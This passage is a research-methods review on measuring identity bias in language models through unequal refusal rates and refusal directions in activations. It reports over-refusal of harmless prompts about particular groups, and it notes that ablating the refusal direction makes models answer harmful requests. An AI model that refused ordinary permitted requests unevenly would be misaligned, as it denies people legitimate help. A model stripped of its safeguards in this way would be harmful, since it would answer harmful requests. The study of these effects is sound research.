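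Refusal rates depended most on the model, followed by the task, the person and then the wording. On the offensiveness task, Llama 2 13B refused 87 per cent of the prompts and Llama 3.2 3B refused 0.1 per cent. Newer Llama and Qwen models mostly refused less than older ones, but Gemma 2 9B refused 13 per cent, compared with 0.2 per cent for the earlier Gemma 7B.

*The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* found a similar pattern in harmless prompts that mention a group. Llama-3.1-8B refused 16.3 per cent of those about Jewish people and 11.5 per cent of those about Latinos, its two highest rates. Newer commercial models also refuse unevenly. *Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 refused 169 neutral prompts in English and none in Swahili. Race and ethnicity accounted for 61.5 per cent of the refusals, and the refusal rate for "Black person" was 17.8 per cent. In *Hearsay*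 (2026), researchers asked Claude, GPT-5.4 and Gemini for diagnoses based on medical images without attaching them. Refusing was the right response, but the refusal rate varied with the patient's stated demographics in six of the nine combinations of model and image type.

A sentence that has nothing to do with the groups can also change the refusal rate. In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, Bose (2026) repeated a classic psychology experiment in which people favour members of their own group even when the groups are arbitrary. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B had to divide points between people who supposedly preferred the painter Klee and people who preferred Kandinsky. The model refused 23.8 per cent of the time when the prompt named the experiment but gave it no personality. Adding a sentence that described the model as warm and cooperative cut this to 2.5 per cent, and describing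 it instead as sceptical and independent-minded cut it to 1.9 per cent. The result is a good reason to keep every other instruction identical when comparing identity words, even though these are not identity groups in the usual sense.

Protection against prejudice is also uneven. Brito, Rios and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Is Not Universal*, found that it varied by up to 42 per cent within a single model, depending on the group under attack. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* reports weaker protection for disabled people across many models. The worst case was Airavata, an Indian model, which produced harmful content for 9 per cent of the toxic prompts about people with mental disabilities. A plausible explanation is that safety data contains fewer examples about disability than about race or religion. If so, a tuned model may process "disabled" and "Muslim" differently simply because its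 training covered religion more thoroughly.

### A refusal gap that seven bias measures missed

Bias audits often delete refusals before scoring the replies. Kashif, Sadek and colleagues (2026) examined what this removes in *Refusal Is Not Scored*. Their 60 prompts asked a model how it would feel about situations such as renting a room to an American or North Korean with a current or past mental health condition. Small versions of Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Mistral each answered every prompt twice, with the rating scale reversed the second time, which gave 360 replies.

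Every confirmed refusal came from Llama. It refused 43 of 60 North Korean prompts and 20 of 60 American ones, a ratio of 2.15 (95 per cent interval 1.52 to 3.31). Kashif and colleagues calculated the interval by resampling whole prompts rather than individual replies, because replies to the same prompt are not independent. They also ran decision prompts, which asked what action to take in matters such as housing assistance. Llama refused 58 of 60 of these for North Koreans and 33 of 60 for Americans, a ratio of 1.76.

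They then put the refusals back and applied seven bias measures to all the replies: two word lists, a toxicity classifier, and four language models that judged whether a reply was biased. None of them detected the refusal gap. The toxicity classifier flagged no refusals. Two of the judges flagged most replies of any kind, so their scores hardly differed between nationalities. The other two rated most refusals as unbiased. Including the refusals therefore made the results look fairer to North Koreans, the group Llama refused more often. With the Llama judge, for example, the rate of biased replies about North Koreans fell from 2.38 to 2.03 times the American rate.

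Including the refusals raised the ratio for one word list, HurtLex, from 0.79 to 1.18. This seemed to reflect the gap, but the ratio rose because the software split "can't" into "can" and "t", and "can" is on the list. With that entry removed, the ratio was 0.77.

A better word list or judge would probably not have helped, because each measure scores one reply at a time and "I can't assist with that request" looks equally harmless whichever group the prompt mentioned. The gap appears only when someone compares refusal rates between groups. Kashif and colleagues therefore recommend reporting refusals for each group alongside the bias found in completed answers.

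They also recommend counting hedged answers separately from refusals, because combining the two can hide a difference between groups. In their data, 20 of 180 replies to the feeling prompts about Americans were refusals, compared with 43 of 180 about North Koreans. Among the remaining replies, 28 of 160 about Americans opened with a disclaimer about being an AI, compared with 8 of 137 about North Koreans. Adding refusals and disclaimers together gives 48 of 180 for Americans and 51 of 180 for North Koreans, which almost removes the gap.

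A difference in punctuation can badly distort a refusal count. The original filter looked for "I can't" with a straight apostrophe, but 20 of Llama's refusals to the North Korean decision prompts used a curly one. The filter would have classed all 20 as answers, cutting the North Korean count from 58 to 38 and the ratio from 1.76 to 1.15. Bose's software also mishandled curly apostrophes, at first recording the refusals as unreadable output, which hid the main result of the experiment.

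Converting all apostrophes to one form fixes this error, but phrase lists can also count real answers as refusals. Kashif and colleagues' filter wrongly flagged four substantive answers to the feeling prompts, all about North Koreans, because they contained a refusal phrase partway through. Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues' list counts any reply that begins with "no," as a refusal, although "no" could answer some of their prompts.

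Language models sort refusals better than these examples might suggest. In *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff*, false refusal rates from two judge models from different families correlated at 0.99, whereas their rates of harmful answers correlated at 0.36. Khorramrouz and Levy used a list of phrases to catch the obvious refusals, about 72 per cent of all replies, and had a language model sort the rest. Their labels agreed closely with those of two people who read 500 replies. Whatever the method, the researcher should read a sample of replies for each group, including some that the software classed as answers, with the identity word hidden if possible.

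### How dropping refusals can reverse a comparison

Suppose a researcher puts two identity words, A and B, into the same 100 prompts and counts the answers that mention violence. Suppose we also know what the model would have written if it had answered every prompt.

| | Word A | Word B |
|---|---|---|
| Violent answers if the model answered all 100 prompts | 30 | 20 |
| Prompts refused | 25 | 5 |
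| Refused prompts that would have had a violent answer | 20 | 1 |
| Violent answers among those given | 10 of 75 (13%) | 19 of 95 (20%) |
| Violent answers to prompts answered with both words | 10 of 75 (13%) | 8 of 75 (11%) |

The model associates group A with violence 30 per cent of the time and group B 20 per cent of the time. After dropping the refusals, the researcher sees 13 per cent for A and 20 per cent for B, and reports that the model associates B with violence more strongly than A.

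The size of the error for each word follows from a short formula:

error = refusal rate × (violent share of given answers − violent share of refused ones)

For A this is 0.25 × (0.13 − 0.80), or about −17 percentage points. For B it is 0.05 × (0.20 − 0.20), which is zero. Refusals distort an average only when the missing answers differ from the remaining ones. This happens when the model refuses the prompts that would have shown the association, and safety training can train it to refuse them.

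In a real experiment, the researcher does not know how the model would have answered the refused prompts, but she can calculate the range of possible totals. If none of the 25 refused prompts for A would have produced a violent answer, the total for A is 10 out of 100. If all of them would have, it is 35. For B the range is 19 to 24. The ranges overlap, so she cannot tell from these data which word has the stronger association. If A's range had started above 24, she could have concluded, despite the refusals, that A has the stronger association.

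She can also keep only the prompts that the model answered with both words. This corrects the order in the example, with 13 per cent for A and 11 per cent for B, because both figures come from the same 75 prompts. But it also shrinks the gap from 10 points to less than 3, because it leaves out the 25 prompts where the words differed most.

The same error occurs in real data. Pipal, Wack and Vogel (2026), in *Who Gets Counted?*, asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to infer race from the names of 19,998 voters in North Carolina, where the voter file records self-reported race. White voters in the sample were on average 4.3 years older than Black voters. Estimates based on Haiku's labels overestimated this gap by 6.0 years.

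Because Pipal and colleagues knew every voter's race, they could split this error exactly. They recalculated the gap using the true race of only those voters whom Haiku had labelled. The result differed from the true gap by 4.4 years, which is the error from selection. The remaining 1.6 years came from wrong labels.

The age error came from which Black voters Haiku left unlabelled, not from the difference in rates (75 per cent of Black voters and 67.5 per cent of White voters were unlabelled). The Black voters for whom it answered "Unknown" had a mean age of 55.0, compared with 50.1 for all Black voters, so the ones it did label were too young on average. Giving Black voters more weight in the calculation would not have corrected this. The Black voters for whom it refused outright tended to be younger, which is another reason to count different kinds of non-answer separately.

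Pipal and colleagues nearly eliminated the age error by filling the gaps with labels from a classifier that always returns one. This method doesn't work for studying a model's own associations, because another model's answers don't reveal them. Researchers can get the missing answers by suppressing refusal inside the model, but they are then measuring an altered model.

### Keeping the activations apart

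Refusals distort activations too, even though every prompt produces activations whether or not the model answers it. Suppose a researcher averages the activations for all the prompts containing each of two words and subtracts one average from the other. If *d* is the difference between the words when the outcome is the same, and *s* is the average difference between refused and answered prompts, she gets

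measured difference = *d* + (refusal rate for A − refusal rate for B) × *s*

Llama's refusal rates on the feeling prompts were 43 out of 60 and 20 out of 60, so the second term is 0.38*s*. The researcher would therefore find a difference between "North Korean" and "American" even if *d* were zero. The formula assumes that refusing changes the activations by the same amount for both words. This is probably not exactly true, but the problem would remain without that assumption.

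Differences in refusal rates can distort probe results just as easily. Suppose a probe can detect only whether Llama is about to refuse. If it labelled every refusal "North Korean" and every other reply "American", it would be right on 43 of the North Korean prompts and 40 of the American ones, or 69 per cent of the total. A researcher expecting 50 per cent from chance could easily take this as evidence that the probe detects nationality. The confusion would be worse with activations from the reply itself, because refusals and answers use different words.

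The main analysis should therefore use only the pairs in which the model answered both prompts. If the model refused both prompts in enough pairs, the researcher can repeat the analysis on those. She should separately report the pairs in which it answered one prompt and refused the other, since they show the effect of refusal most directly. Hedged answers should be handled the same way. This can leave very little data, since Llama gave only 17 answers to the North Korean feeling prompts, so at most 17 of the 60 pairs would remain.

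Activations from the answered prompts may still contain a refusal signal, which may be stronger for one identity word than for another. Excluding refused prompts tends to remove those where the signal was strongest, so the remaining difference between the words is probably an underestimate.

### Gaps in one model, and models that never refuse

Many of these disparities come from a single model. All the refusals confirmed by Kashif and colleagues came from Llama 3.1, which may have refused North Korean prompts because of sanctions as well as nationality. *Dialect vs Demographics* could analyse refusals only in Gemma because its other model, from the Qwen family, never refused. *VISTA* (2026) tested six models on images of people, and two of them, Qwen2-VL and Phi-3.5-Vision, produced nearly all the refusals. Qwen2-VL refused least often for Black people and Phi-3.5-Vision for Middle Eastern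 people. The other four models refused at most 2.2 per cent of the time for any group. Gemini refused none of the neutral prompts that GPT-5.2 sometimes refused in English.

A refusal count for one model is thus poor evidence about another, and a small change to the prompt can matter as much as a change of model. In Pipal and colleagues' study, Haiku labelled 54 per cent of voters when given their names alone, but 31 per cent when also given their counties. With one wording of the request, it refused 99 per cent of the names. Researchers need to count refusals with the same model, language and prompts they will use when recording activations.

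A model with no recorded refusals may still refuse occasionally, or hedge more about some groups than others. Bose calculates that zero refusals in 120 runs is compatible with a true rate of about 3 per cent. Gemma and Mistral refused none of Kashif and colleagues' feeling prompts, but 10 of their 120 combined replies about Americans opened with a disclaimer, compared with only 1 of 120 about North Koreans.

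A model that answers every prompt may still have a refusal signal in its activations. The format of the question can change how often a model refuses. On the offensiveness task in Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues' study, Llama 3 8B refused 55 per cent of prompts when it could answer freely, compared with an average of 23 per cent across all formats, including those that required it to choose a label. An instruction to pick a label can suppress a refusal, but it may not change how the model processes the identity word before it answers.

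## Building a refusal direction and knowing what it measures

To look for a refusal signal in prompts the model answered, researchers usually measure how far each prompt's activation lies along the refusal direction, which runs from the average activation for harmless requests to the average for harmful ones. This score is easy to compute but harder to interpret, because harmful requests differ from harmless ones in more ways than whether the model refuses them.

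### From two sets of requests to one score

The researcher runs a set of harmful requests and a set of harmless ones through the tuned model and records one activation per request, always at the same layer and token position. Chat models wrap each request in a template whose last tokens, the generation boundary, mark the end of the user's turn and the start of the answer. The researcher usually records the activation at one of these tokens. They are the same for every request, so any difference between the activations there comes from the text before them.

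If *h*₁ to *h*ₙ are the activations for the harmful requests and *g*₁ to *g*ₘ those for the harmless ones, the direction is a difference in means:

*μ*(harmful) = (*h*₁ + … + *h*ₙ) ÷ *n*

*μ*(harmless) = (*g*₁ + … + *g*ₘ) ÷ *m*

*r* = *μ*(harmful) − *μ*(harmless)

The length of *r*, written ‖*r*‖, is the distance between the two averages. Dividing *r* by its length gives a direction *r̂* of length 1. The score of a new activation *x* is its projection onto that direction, which means multiplying matching numbers and adding up the products:

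score(*x*) = *x* · *r̂* = *x*₁*r̂*₁ + *x*₂*r̂*₂ + …

Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but two are enough for an example. Suppose three harmless requests give (1, 2), (3, 2) and (2, 5), with an average of (2, 3). Three harmful requests give (5, 6), (4, 8) and (6, 7), with an average of (5, 7). Then *r* is (3, 4), its length is √(9 + 16) = 5, and *r̂* is (0.6, 0.8). The harmless average scores 2 × 0.6 + 3 × 0.8 = 3.6 and the harmful average scores 8.6.

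Now suppose a prompt with an identity word gives (4, 4) and the same prompt with a matched neutral word gives (3, 3). They score 5.6 and 4.2. These raw scores mean little alone, so it helps to rescale them until the harmless average is 0 and the harmful average is 1:

relative score = (score(*x*) − score(*μ*(harmless))) ÷ ‖*r*‖

The prompt with the identity word scores 0.40, and the one with the neutral word scores 0.12. Swapping in the identity word moved the prompt 28 per cent of the distance between the average harmless request and the average harmful one.

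Moving an activation at a right angle to *r* doesn't change its score. For example, a move of (4, −3) covers a distance of 5, as far as the gap between the averages, but changes the score by 4 × 0.6 − 3 × 0.8 = 0. The score can therefore separate caution from other effects of an identity word, but it can't detect any kind of caution at a right angle to *r*.

### What the original experiments established

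The method became standard in refusal research after *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) applied it to 13 open chat models from five families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, the researchers used 128 harmful instructions from four public collections and 128 harmless ones from Alpaca, a general instruction dataset. They computed a candidate direction at every layer and every template token after the instruction. They used another 32 instructions of each kind to pick the candidate with the strongest effect on refusal and the least effect on the model's other behaviour.

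Adding the chosen direction to the activations made the models refuse harmless instructions they normally followed. When asked for three health benefits of yoga, Gemma 7B said it was unable to provide the information and that yoga could be dangerous. Removing the direction made the models refuse far fewer harmful requests.

These results are good evidence that the models use something along this direction when they refuse. They don't establish that a high score means "about to refuse". Nearly all the harmful requests ended in refusal and nearly all the harmless ones in an answer, so the average difference mixes harmfulness with refusal. Simple algebra shows the mixture, with each term standing for an average activation:

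refused harmful − answered harmless = (refused harmful − answered harmful) + (answered harmful − answered harmless)

The first bracket compares harmful requests with different outcomes, and the second compares answered requests that differ in harmfulness. An identity word could raise the score through either bracket.

The direction may also overlap with abilities unrelated to safety. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) removed the direction from Gemma 2 9B, and the model's score on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, fell from 61.1 to 52.8. Removing a different direction, which they had optimised to control refusal with fewer side effects, lowered the score only to 56.7.

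### Harmfulness and refusal at different tokens

Models sometimes answer a harmful request or refuse a harmless one. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses these exceptions to distinguish harmfulness from refusal in a model's activations. The activations for an answered harmful request should lie near those for refused harmful requests if activations group by harmfulness, and near those for answered harmless requests if they group by refusal.

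In Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2 chat models, activations grouped by harmfulness at the last token of the user's instruction and by refusal at the last token of the whole prompt, including the template. Zhao and colleagues also checked the neighbouring tokens, but both kinds of exception grouped by harmfulness in every model only at the last instruction token.

Zhao and colleagues therefore applied the same formula at both positions. The difference between harmful and harmless requests gave a harmfulness direction at the last instruction token and a refusal direction at the last prompt token. In Llama 2, they found that the cosine similarity between the two directions was only about 0.1.

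Zhao and colleagues note that the grouping alone has another possible explanation. A model that refuses a harmless request may have come to misjudge it as harmful by the last token, in which case the activations there would still reflect harmfulness. Steering was needed to settle this, but adding either direction made the models refuse harmless requests, so the team needed a task in which judging a request harmful and refusing it would produce different words. They added the question "Could this user prompt cause harm?" and told the model to reply "Certainly" if the prompt could cause harm and "No" otherwise.

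For a request about making a cake, the model normally replied "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed the reply to "Certainly", but adding the refusal direction generally left it as "No". Zhao and colleagues conclude that the refusal direction produces refusals without changing the model's judgement of harm.

The result for the harmfulness direction is more convincing, because a refusal would not begin with "Certainly". The result for the refusal direction is ambiguous, since "No" is both the correct answer about the cake and a plausible start to a refusal. Adding the refusal direction also produced "No" for a harmful request, where the correct answer was "Certainly". The direction may just push the model towards negative replies, in which case the cake test is weak evidence about the model's judgement. In an online discussion of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, one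 of its authors said that under steering in this test, the model sometimes ignored the question and declined to answer, and sometimes replied with something like "No".

The distinction between harmfulness and refusal may hold less well in future models. *HARC* (2026) also treats the two as separable, but presents a fine-tuning method that couples their directions to make models safer. In a model trained this way, the two scores would probably rise and fall together more often.

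### Eleven kinds of refusal

Models also decline requests that aren't harmful, for instance because a question is incomplete or asks for something they can't do. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) builds separate directions for 11 categories of request in Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 7B. Each direction comes from 32 prompts in one category and 32 harmless prompts.

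In Gemma, the directions for hate speech and for help with crimes had a cosine similarity of 0.92. The similarity was 0.42 between hate speech and requests that treat the model as a person, and 0.13 between general safety and incomplete requests. Two random directions in Gemma's 3,584-dimensional activation space typically have a cosine similarity of about ±0.017 (1 ÷ √3,584). Directions built from different samples of the same category had average similarities above 0.95. The categories therefore have different directions, but most overlap far more than chance would produce.

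Despite these differences, adding any of the 11 directions at high strength had nearly the same effect. Gemma refused almost every prompt, harmful or harmless. Joad and colleagues describe this as a single control knob for refusal. Part of the similarity must come from the high strength, because any two directions look alike once both make a model refuse everything. At a moderate strength, the share of harmless prompts that Gemma refused ranged from 38 per cent with the direction for incomplete requests to 82 per cent with the one for unqualified professional advice.

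The directions also affected the reasons given for refusing. When Gemma was steered with the direction for requests that treat it as a person, all its refusals gave the limits of what an AI can do as the reason. With the direction for incomplete requests, 76 per cent of its replies described the request as unclear. The pattern was weaker in Llama, where safety was the most common reason given with the first direction.

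Khindkar and Povarova (2026), in *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, measured the effect on wording more closely. They asked Gemma questions about its own instructions that it already declined to answer, such as "What is your system prompt?", and added a direction built from harmful and ordinary requests. Gemma still declined more than 80 per cent of the time, but words about harm, danger and illegality rose from 2.55 to 10.37 per 100 tokens. Random directions of the same length gave rates between 1.13 and 2.16. The test used only ten prompts, but the effect appeared in all of them. A score on such a direction may therefore reflect the language of a safety refusal as well as the decision to refuse.

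The categories differed more when Joad and colleagues removed directions instead of adding them. No direction built from a single category eliminated more than about 14 per cent of Gemma's refusals across a mixed set of prompts, while the best direction built from several categories eliminated 81 per cent. A refusal direction built only from weapons requests might miss much of a model's caution about other subjects.

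Joad and colleagues' finding about false refusals matters most for identity words. They compared harmless requests that Gemma refused with harmless requests that it answered, which gives a refusal direction built without harmful requests. Its cosine similarity with the usual direction averaged about 0.10. They conclude that the usual direction is specific to the contrast between harmful and harmless requests, not a general refusal axis. This seems to conflict with Zhao and colleagues' claim that activations near the end of the prompt group by whether the model refuses, although the two studies tested different models.

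If that figure applied to every false refusal, the usual direction would measure very little of the caution that a harmless sentence about a religion might trigger. In another comparison from the same study, the direction for 23 harmless XSTest prompts that the model refused had a higher similarity with the usual one, 0.53. XSTest prompts sound harmful because of particular words, as a sentence with an identity word might, so the higher figure could be more relevant. But it comes from only 23 prompts, and neither comparison used identity words. A researcher with enough false refusals in her own data can build this direction from them and check how similar it is to the usual one.

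### Directions that averaging does not find

Averaging produces one direction for each layer and position. Wollschläger and colleagues searched for others by optimisation. They started with a random direction and adjusted it until adding it made the model refuse harmless requests and removing it suppressed refusals, while changing ordinary answers as little as possible.

They then looked for whole families of such directions in Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models. If *b*₁, *b*₂ and *b*₃ are perpendicular directions, the family consists of every mixture

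*λ*₁*b*₁ + *λ*₂*b*₂ + *λ*₃*b*₃

in which no *λ* is negative and at least one is positive. In three dimensions, these mixtures fill a cone with its tip at the origin. Wollschläger and colleagues found cones of up to five dimensions in all the models they tested, although the weakest directions in a cone became less effective as its dimensions increased. Within the Qwen family, larger models could support cones of more dimensions.

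Even when two directions were perpendicular, removing one at an early layer changed how strongly the other appeared in later layers, because the layers transform activations without preserving right angles. The researchers therefore imposed a stricter condition, that removing either direction must leave the other's cosine similarity with the activations unchanged at every layer. They still found several directions that affected refusal more than random ones did. Removing these together had a larger effect than removing any one, which suggests that they act on partly separate mechanisms.

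A direction can control refusal even if the model doesn't use it on ordinary prompts, because optimisation may find directions that no normal text would activate. Wollschläger and colleagues partly answered this objection by showing that changes to the prompt's text could weaken one of the independent directions. However, they had to search specifically for text that did so, and they optimised all their directions towards the same target replies. In an identity-word experiment, it is safest to conclude that a score near zero on the averaged direction rules out a refusal signal only along that direction.

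### Whether the direction tracks the form of a request

A more radical objection, made on an online forum, is that refusal directions mostly track grammar. The test behind it used 20 sets of four sentences, each with a request and a statement about something harmful and a request and a statement about something neutral. In nine models, whether a sentence was a request or a statement affected its score about eight times as much as whether its subject was harmful or neutral. Some of these were base models, which ranked a collection of harmful requests in nearly the same order as the tuned models did. If the direction exists before safety training, the argument goes, it can't be a product of that training.

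This evidence is weaker than it looks because the test did not use the usual refusal direction. Its direction was computed from pairs of stock phrases, such as an apology and a cheerful agreement, using activations averaged over whole texts. Neutral sentences usually scored higher on it than harmful ones, which suggests that it did not measure what Arditi and colleagues' direction measures. The test also did not check whether adding this direction makes a model refuse. We would expect similar rankings in base models if the direction measures a feature of writing style that models learn in pretraining. These rankings don't conflict with Du and colleagues' finding that the base model's own refusal direction had little effect on tuned Llama and Gemma models.

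A follow-up result is harder to dismiss because the direction was built from pairs of harmful and neutral requests, which had the same form. Its scores still depended far more on form than on content. This can happen because a direction may partly align with the difference between requests and statements even if no one intended it to. That difference is large, so even a slight alignment can outweigh the effect of content.

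Other results suggest that refusal directions capture more than grammar and topic. In *Refusal Direction Is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that directions derived from one language also worked in others. The directions therefore can't depend on English grammar alone, though they could still reflect the difference between requests and statements, which every language marks. Joad and colleagues had a language model rewrite their prompts to invite a different kind of refusal on the same topic, then rebuilt the directions. In four of six cases, Gemma's explanations for refusing shifted towards the new kind. The largest shift was from 6 to 26 replies out of 50.

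Refusal directions usually come from requests, but researchers often study identity words in statements such as "My neighbour is Muslim". A neutral statement might have a relative score of 0.5 simply because it is a statement, so the score of a single sentence is weak evidence of caution. The useful measure is the difference in score between two sentences that are identical except that one contains the identity word and the other its matched neutral word.

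### Choosing the requests

The harmful requests should cover several subjects, such as weapons, fraud, burglary and malware, because directions from a single category transfer poorly. The harmless requests should resemble them in length, grammar and vocabulary. For example, a request about killing someone is better matched with a request to kill a computer process than with a question about the speed of light, because fewer irrelevant differences then affect the average. The researcher should check whether the model refuses or answers each request, and set aside the harmless requests it refuses and the harmful ones it answers for testing.

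A small number of requests is enough to give a stable direction. In Joad and colleagues' study, directions built from 32 requests of each kind had an average cosine similarity of 0.96 with one built from nearly 20,000. But stability within one pool of prompts doesn't guarantee reliable results. When the team drew five samples of 33 harmful prompts from across the 11 categories, the resulting directions eliminated between 17 and 64 per cent of Qwen 7B's refusals. Arditi and colleagues used 128 requests of each kind, which is a reasonable starting point. Building the direction from several different samples will show whether the results depend on the choice of requests.

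Neither the harmful nor the harmless set should contain identity words. Hateful requests often name a group, so including them would make group names more common in the harmful set than in the harmless one. The direction would then partly represent the words the researcher wants to test.

Suppose we add a third number to the earlier example, and it represents only religion. The harmless average is now (2, 3, 0), but some harmful requests mention Muslims, so the harmful average is (5, 7, 2). The direction becomes (3, 4, 2), with a length of √29, or about 5.39. If the word "Muslim" adds (0, 0, 2) to the activation of a harmless sentence, it raises the score by 2 × 2 ÷ 5.39, or 0.74. That is 14 per cent of the gap between the averages, although the word has added no caution. Without religious words in the contrast set, the direction would be (3, 4, 0) and the score would not change.

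Leaving out hateful requests could make the direction less sensitive to caution about prejudice. The similarity of 0.92 between the directions for hate speech and for help with crimes suggests the loss would be small, at least in Gemma. Another option is to build the direction from charged and neutral words instead of whole requests, but this raises separate questions about which words to match.

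### Computing both directions and testing them

The researcher should compute a harmfulness direction at the last instruction token and a refusal direction at the last prompt token, then compare the scores of the identity word and its neutral partner on each direction. If only the refusal score is higher for the identity word, the most likely explanation is learned caution, as when a harmless word has become a refusal trigger. If the harmfulness score is higher, the model may be representing the sentence as a possible source of harm, whether or not it tends to refuse.

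A higher harmfulness score for "Muslim" could mean that the model considers Muslims dangerous, or that it represents the sentence as the opening of an attack on Muslims. The harmfulness direction was not built to distinguish harm done by a group from harm done to it. Testing the word in sentences where the group is clearly the victim, and in others where the group is clearly harmless, would help separate the two explanations.

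When a model writes out its reasoning before answering, researchers also have to choose where to extract the refusal direction. *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026) extracts it either at the end of the instruction or at the end of the reasoning. The later position reflects what the model has written as well as what the user asked, so the earlier one is better for studying how the model first responds to an identity word.

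Both directions need testing on requests that weren't used to build them. Khindkar and Povarova point out that with ten prompts of each kind and 3,584 numbers per activation, a linear classifier can always separate the two sets perfectly. Separating the original requests is therefore no evidence that a direction measures anything. New harmful requests should score clearly higher than new harmless ones. A harder test is to compare harmless requests that the model refused with harmful requests that it answered. The refusal score should be higher for the refused harmless requests, and the harmfulness score should be higher for the answered harmful ones.

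Adding the refusal direction to harmless prompts should also make refusals more common than adding random directions of the same length. If it doesn't, the direction may separate the two kinds of request without influencing the model's behaviour. Researchers should fix the layer before they look at the identity words, because with dozens of layers to choose from, one will probably show a difference by chance.

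Random directions also help judge the size of an identity word's effect. If replacing the neutral word with the identity word moves an activation by a distance of 30, its score on a random direction in Gemma will typically change by about 30 ÷ √3,584, or 0.5. A change of 5 on the refusal direction would therefore need an explanation, but a change of 0.6 would not.

Comparing with random directions can be too generous, because activations vary much more along some directions than others, and a random direction is unlikely to point along those with the most variation. A stricter control is to split the harmless requests into random halves, subtract one half's average activation from the other's, and scale the result to length 1. Repeating this a few hundred times gives a set of directions that reflect ordinary variation between prompts but have no systematic connection with harm or refusal.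 The researcher should treat the identity word's change in score as a refusal signal only if it falls well outside the range of changes along these directions.

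## Choosing the words and the position at which to read them

A score on the refusal direction depends on which words the researcher compares and which token she reads. *Which Words a Model Fears* provides the most detailed evidence on both choices. In that study, Zhang and colleagues appended harm words such as "bomb" to prompts. Few of the words concern identity, but the design would suit identity words well. The study also shows that the activation of the word itself, which is the most obvious one to read, can be badly misleading.

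### Splitting a word's effect into four parts

Zhang and colleagues took 24 pairs of harm and neutral words, such as "illegal" and "compass", and added each word in turn to the end of each of their 96 prompts. For each prompt and pair, they subtracted the activation with the neutral word from the activation with the harm word. This removes what the two texts have in common, including the effect of adding a stray word to a prompt.

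Each difference is then the sum of four parts:

difference = shared part + prompt part + word part + interaction

The shared part is the average of all the differences. The prompt part is how far one prompt's average lies from that overall average, and the word part is how far one word pair's average lies from it. The interaction is the remainder, an effect that a word has only in a particular prompt.

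Here is an example with two prompts, two pairs of words and activations of only one number:

| Difference at the boundary | Pair 1 | Pair 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt A | 9 | 3 | 6 |
| Prompt B | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Average | 6 | 2 | 4 |

The shared part is 4. Prompt A and pair 1 each contribute 6 − 4 = 2, and the interaction in the top left cell is 9 − 4 − 2 − 2 = 1. To compare the sizes of the parts, we square each part in every cell and add up its squares over the four cells. The result is 64 for the shared part, 16 for the prompts, 16 for the words and 4 for the interaction. These add up to 100, the same as the sum of the squared differences (81 + 9 + 9 + 1), so the shared part accounts for 64 per cent. A real activation contains thousands of numbers, so the researcher does this for each one and adds the results.

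Now suppose she reads the same texts at the word's own token and finds differences of 7 and −3 for prompt A, and 3 and −3 for prompt B. The shared part is only 1, while the word parts are +4 and −4. By the same arithmetic, the word part accounts for 64 out of 76, or 84 per cent. The two pairs move the activation in opposite directions, so their average describes neither pair well.

In Qwen3.5-4B, the model on which Zhang and colleagues developed the method, the shared part accounted for 30 per cent of the squared difference at the first of the two boundary tokens they read. The prompt part accounted for 32 per cent, the word part for 15 per cent and the interaction for 23 per cent. For 21 of the 24 harm words, the average shift had a cosine similarity of at least 0.82 with the shared part. The exceptions were "rifle", "bomb" and "grenade", which also had the weakest effects on refusal.

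One sentence is not enough, because the prompt part and the interaction both depend on the prompt and together make up 55 per cent of the squared difference. In a single prompt, they would outweigh the 45 per cent that stays the same across prompts. Averaging over ten unrelated prompts would cut their squared size from 55 to about 5.5, while the rest would stay at 45. The shares for identity words may well be different, and measuring them also takes more than one sentence.

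### The word's own token and the generation boundary

At the harm word's own token, 70 to 88 per cent of the difference was specific to the word. The difference at this position barely predicted whether the model would refuse more often, with a rank correlation of about 0.2 (1 would mean the same order, 0 no relation). At the generation boundary, the part shared across words was larger than the word-specific part from layer 12 of 32 onwards, and the correlation rose to 0.65.

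To get the figure of 0.65, Zhang and colleagues divided the prompts and the pairs of words into four groups each, and built the direction for every test from prompts and words in the other groups. They also removed each prompt's and each word's average effect before calculating the correlation, so the correlation can't simply reflect some words being more alarming than others. In a separate test of all eight models, the correlation ranged from 0.32 in the smallest Qwen model to 0.77 in Qwen3.5-9B.

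The boundary shift also affects refusal. Adding 1.5 times a model's average shift to prompts without a harm word raised the refusal rate by 4 to 39 percentage points, depending on the model. Adding random directions of the same length changed it by at most 2 points. In a smaller test on Qwen3.5-4B, nearly all the effect came from the last token before the answer.

### Why a word can look clean and still raise refusal

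A researcher cannot safely conclude that "Muslim" triggers no caution just because the activation at that word scores low on the refusal direction. Zhang and colleagues ran words through Qwen3.5-4B without any context and scored their activations on this direction. They then compared the scores with how far each word moved the boundary activation when it was appended to a prompt. The rank correlation lay between −0.35 and 0.04, so the scores either failed to predict the movement or tended to be lower for words that caused more of it.

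The word's activation did contain the relevant information, but not along that direction. A regression on the full activation predicted the boundary shift with a rank correlation of up to 0.84.

An example with two-number activations shows how both results can hold. Suppose the refusal direction is (0, 1), so the score is the second number. At its own token, a charged word has the activation (5, 0) and its neutral partner has (1, 0), so both score 0. Attention passes the first number to the boundary, where a later feed-forward step multiplies it by 0.8 and writes the result into the second number. The boundary then scores 4 with the charged word and 0.8 with the neutral one, a difference of 3.2 created by the feed-forward step.

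Something similar seems to happen in Qwen3.5-4B. Feed-forward steps wrote 73 per cent of the boundary shift along the direction, and nearly all of the shift came from layer 18 onwards. Information that attention copied directly from the harm word accounted for 1 per cent. Attention weights were no larger for harm words than for neutral ones, so they would not have revealed the effect either.

That analysis covers one model, but a broader study found the same division of labour. Weng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, compared 18 base models with their tuned versions, from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. They converted activations into predictions of the next token and calculated

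refusal evidence = log(total weight of refusing words) − log(total weight of complying words)

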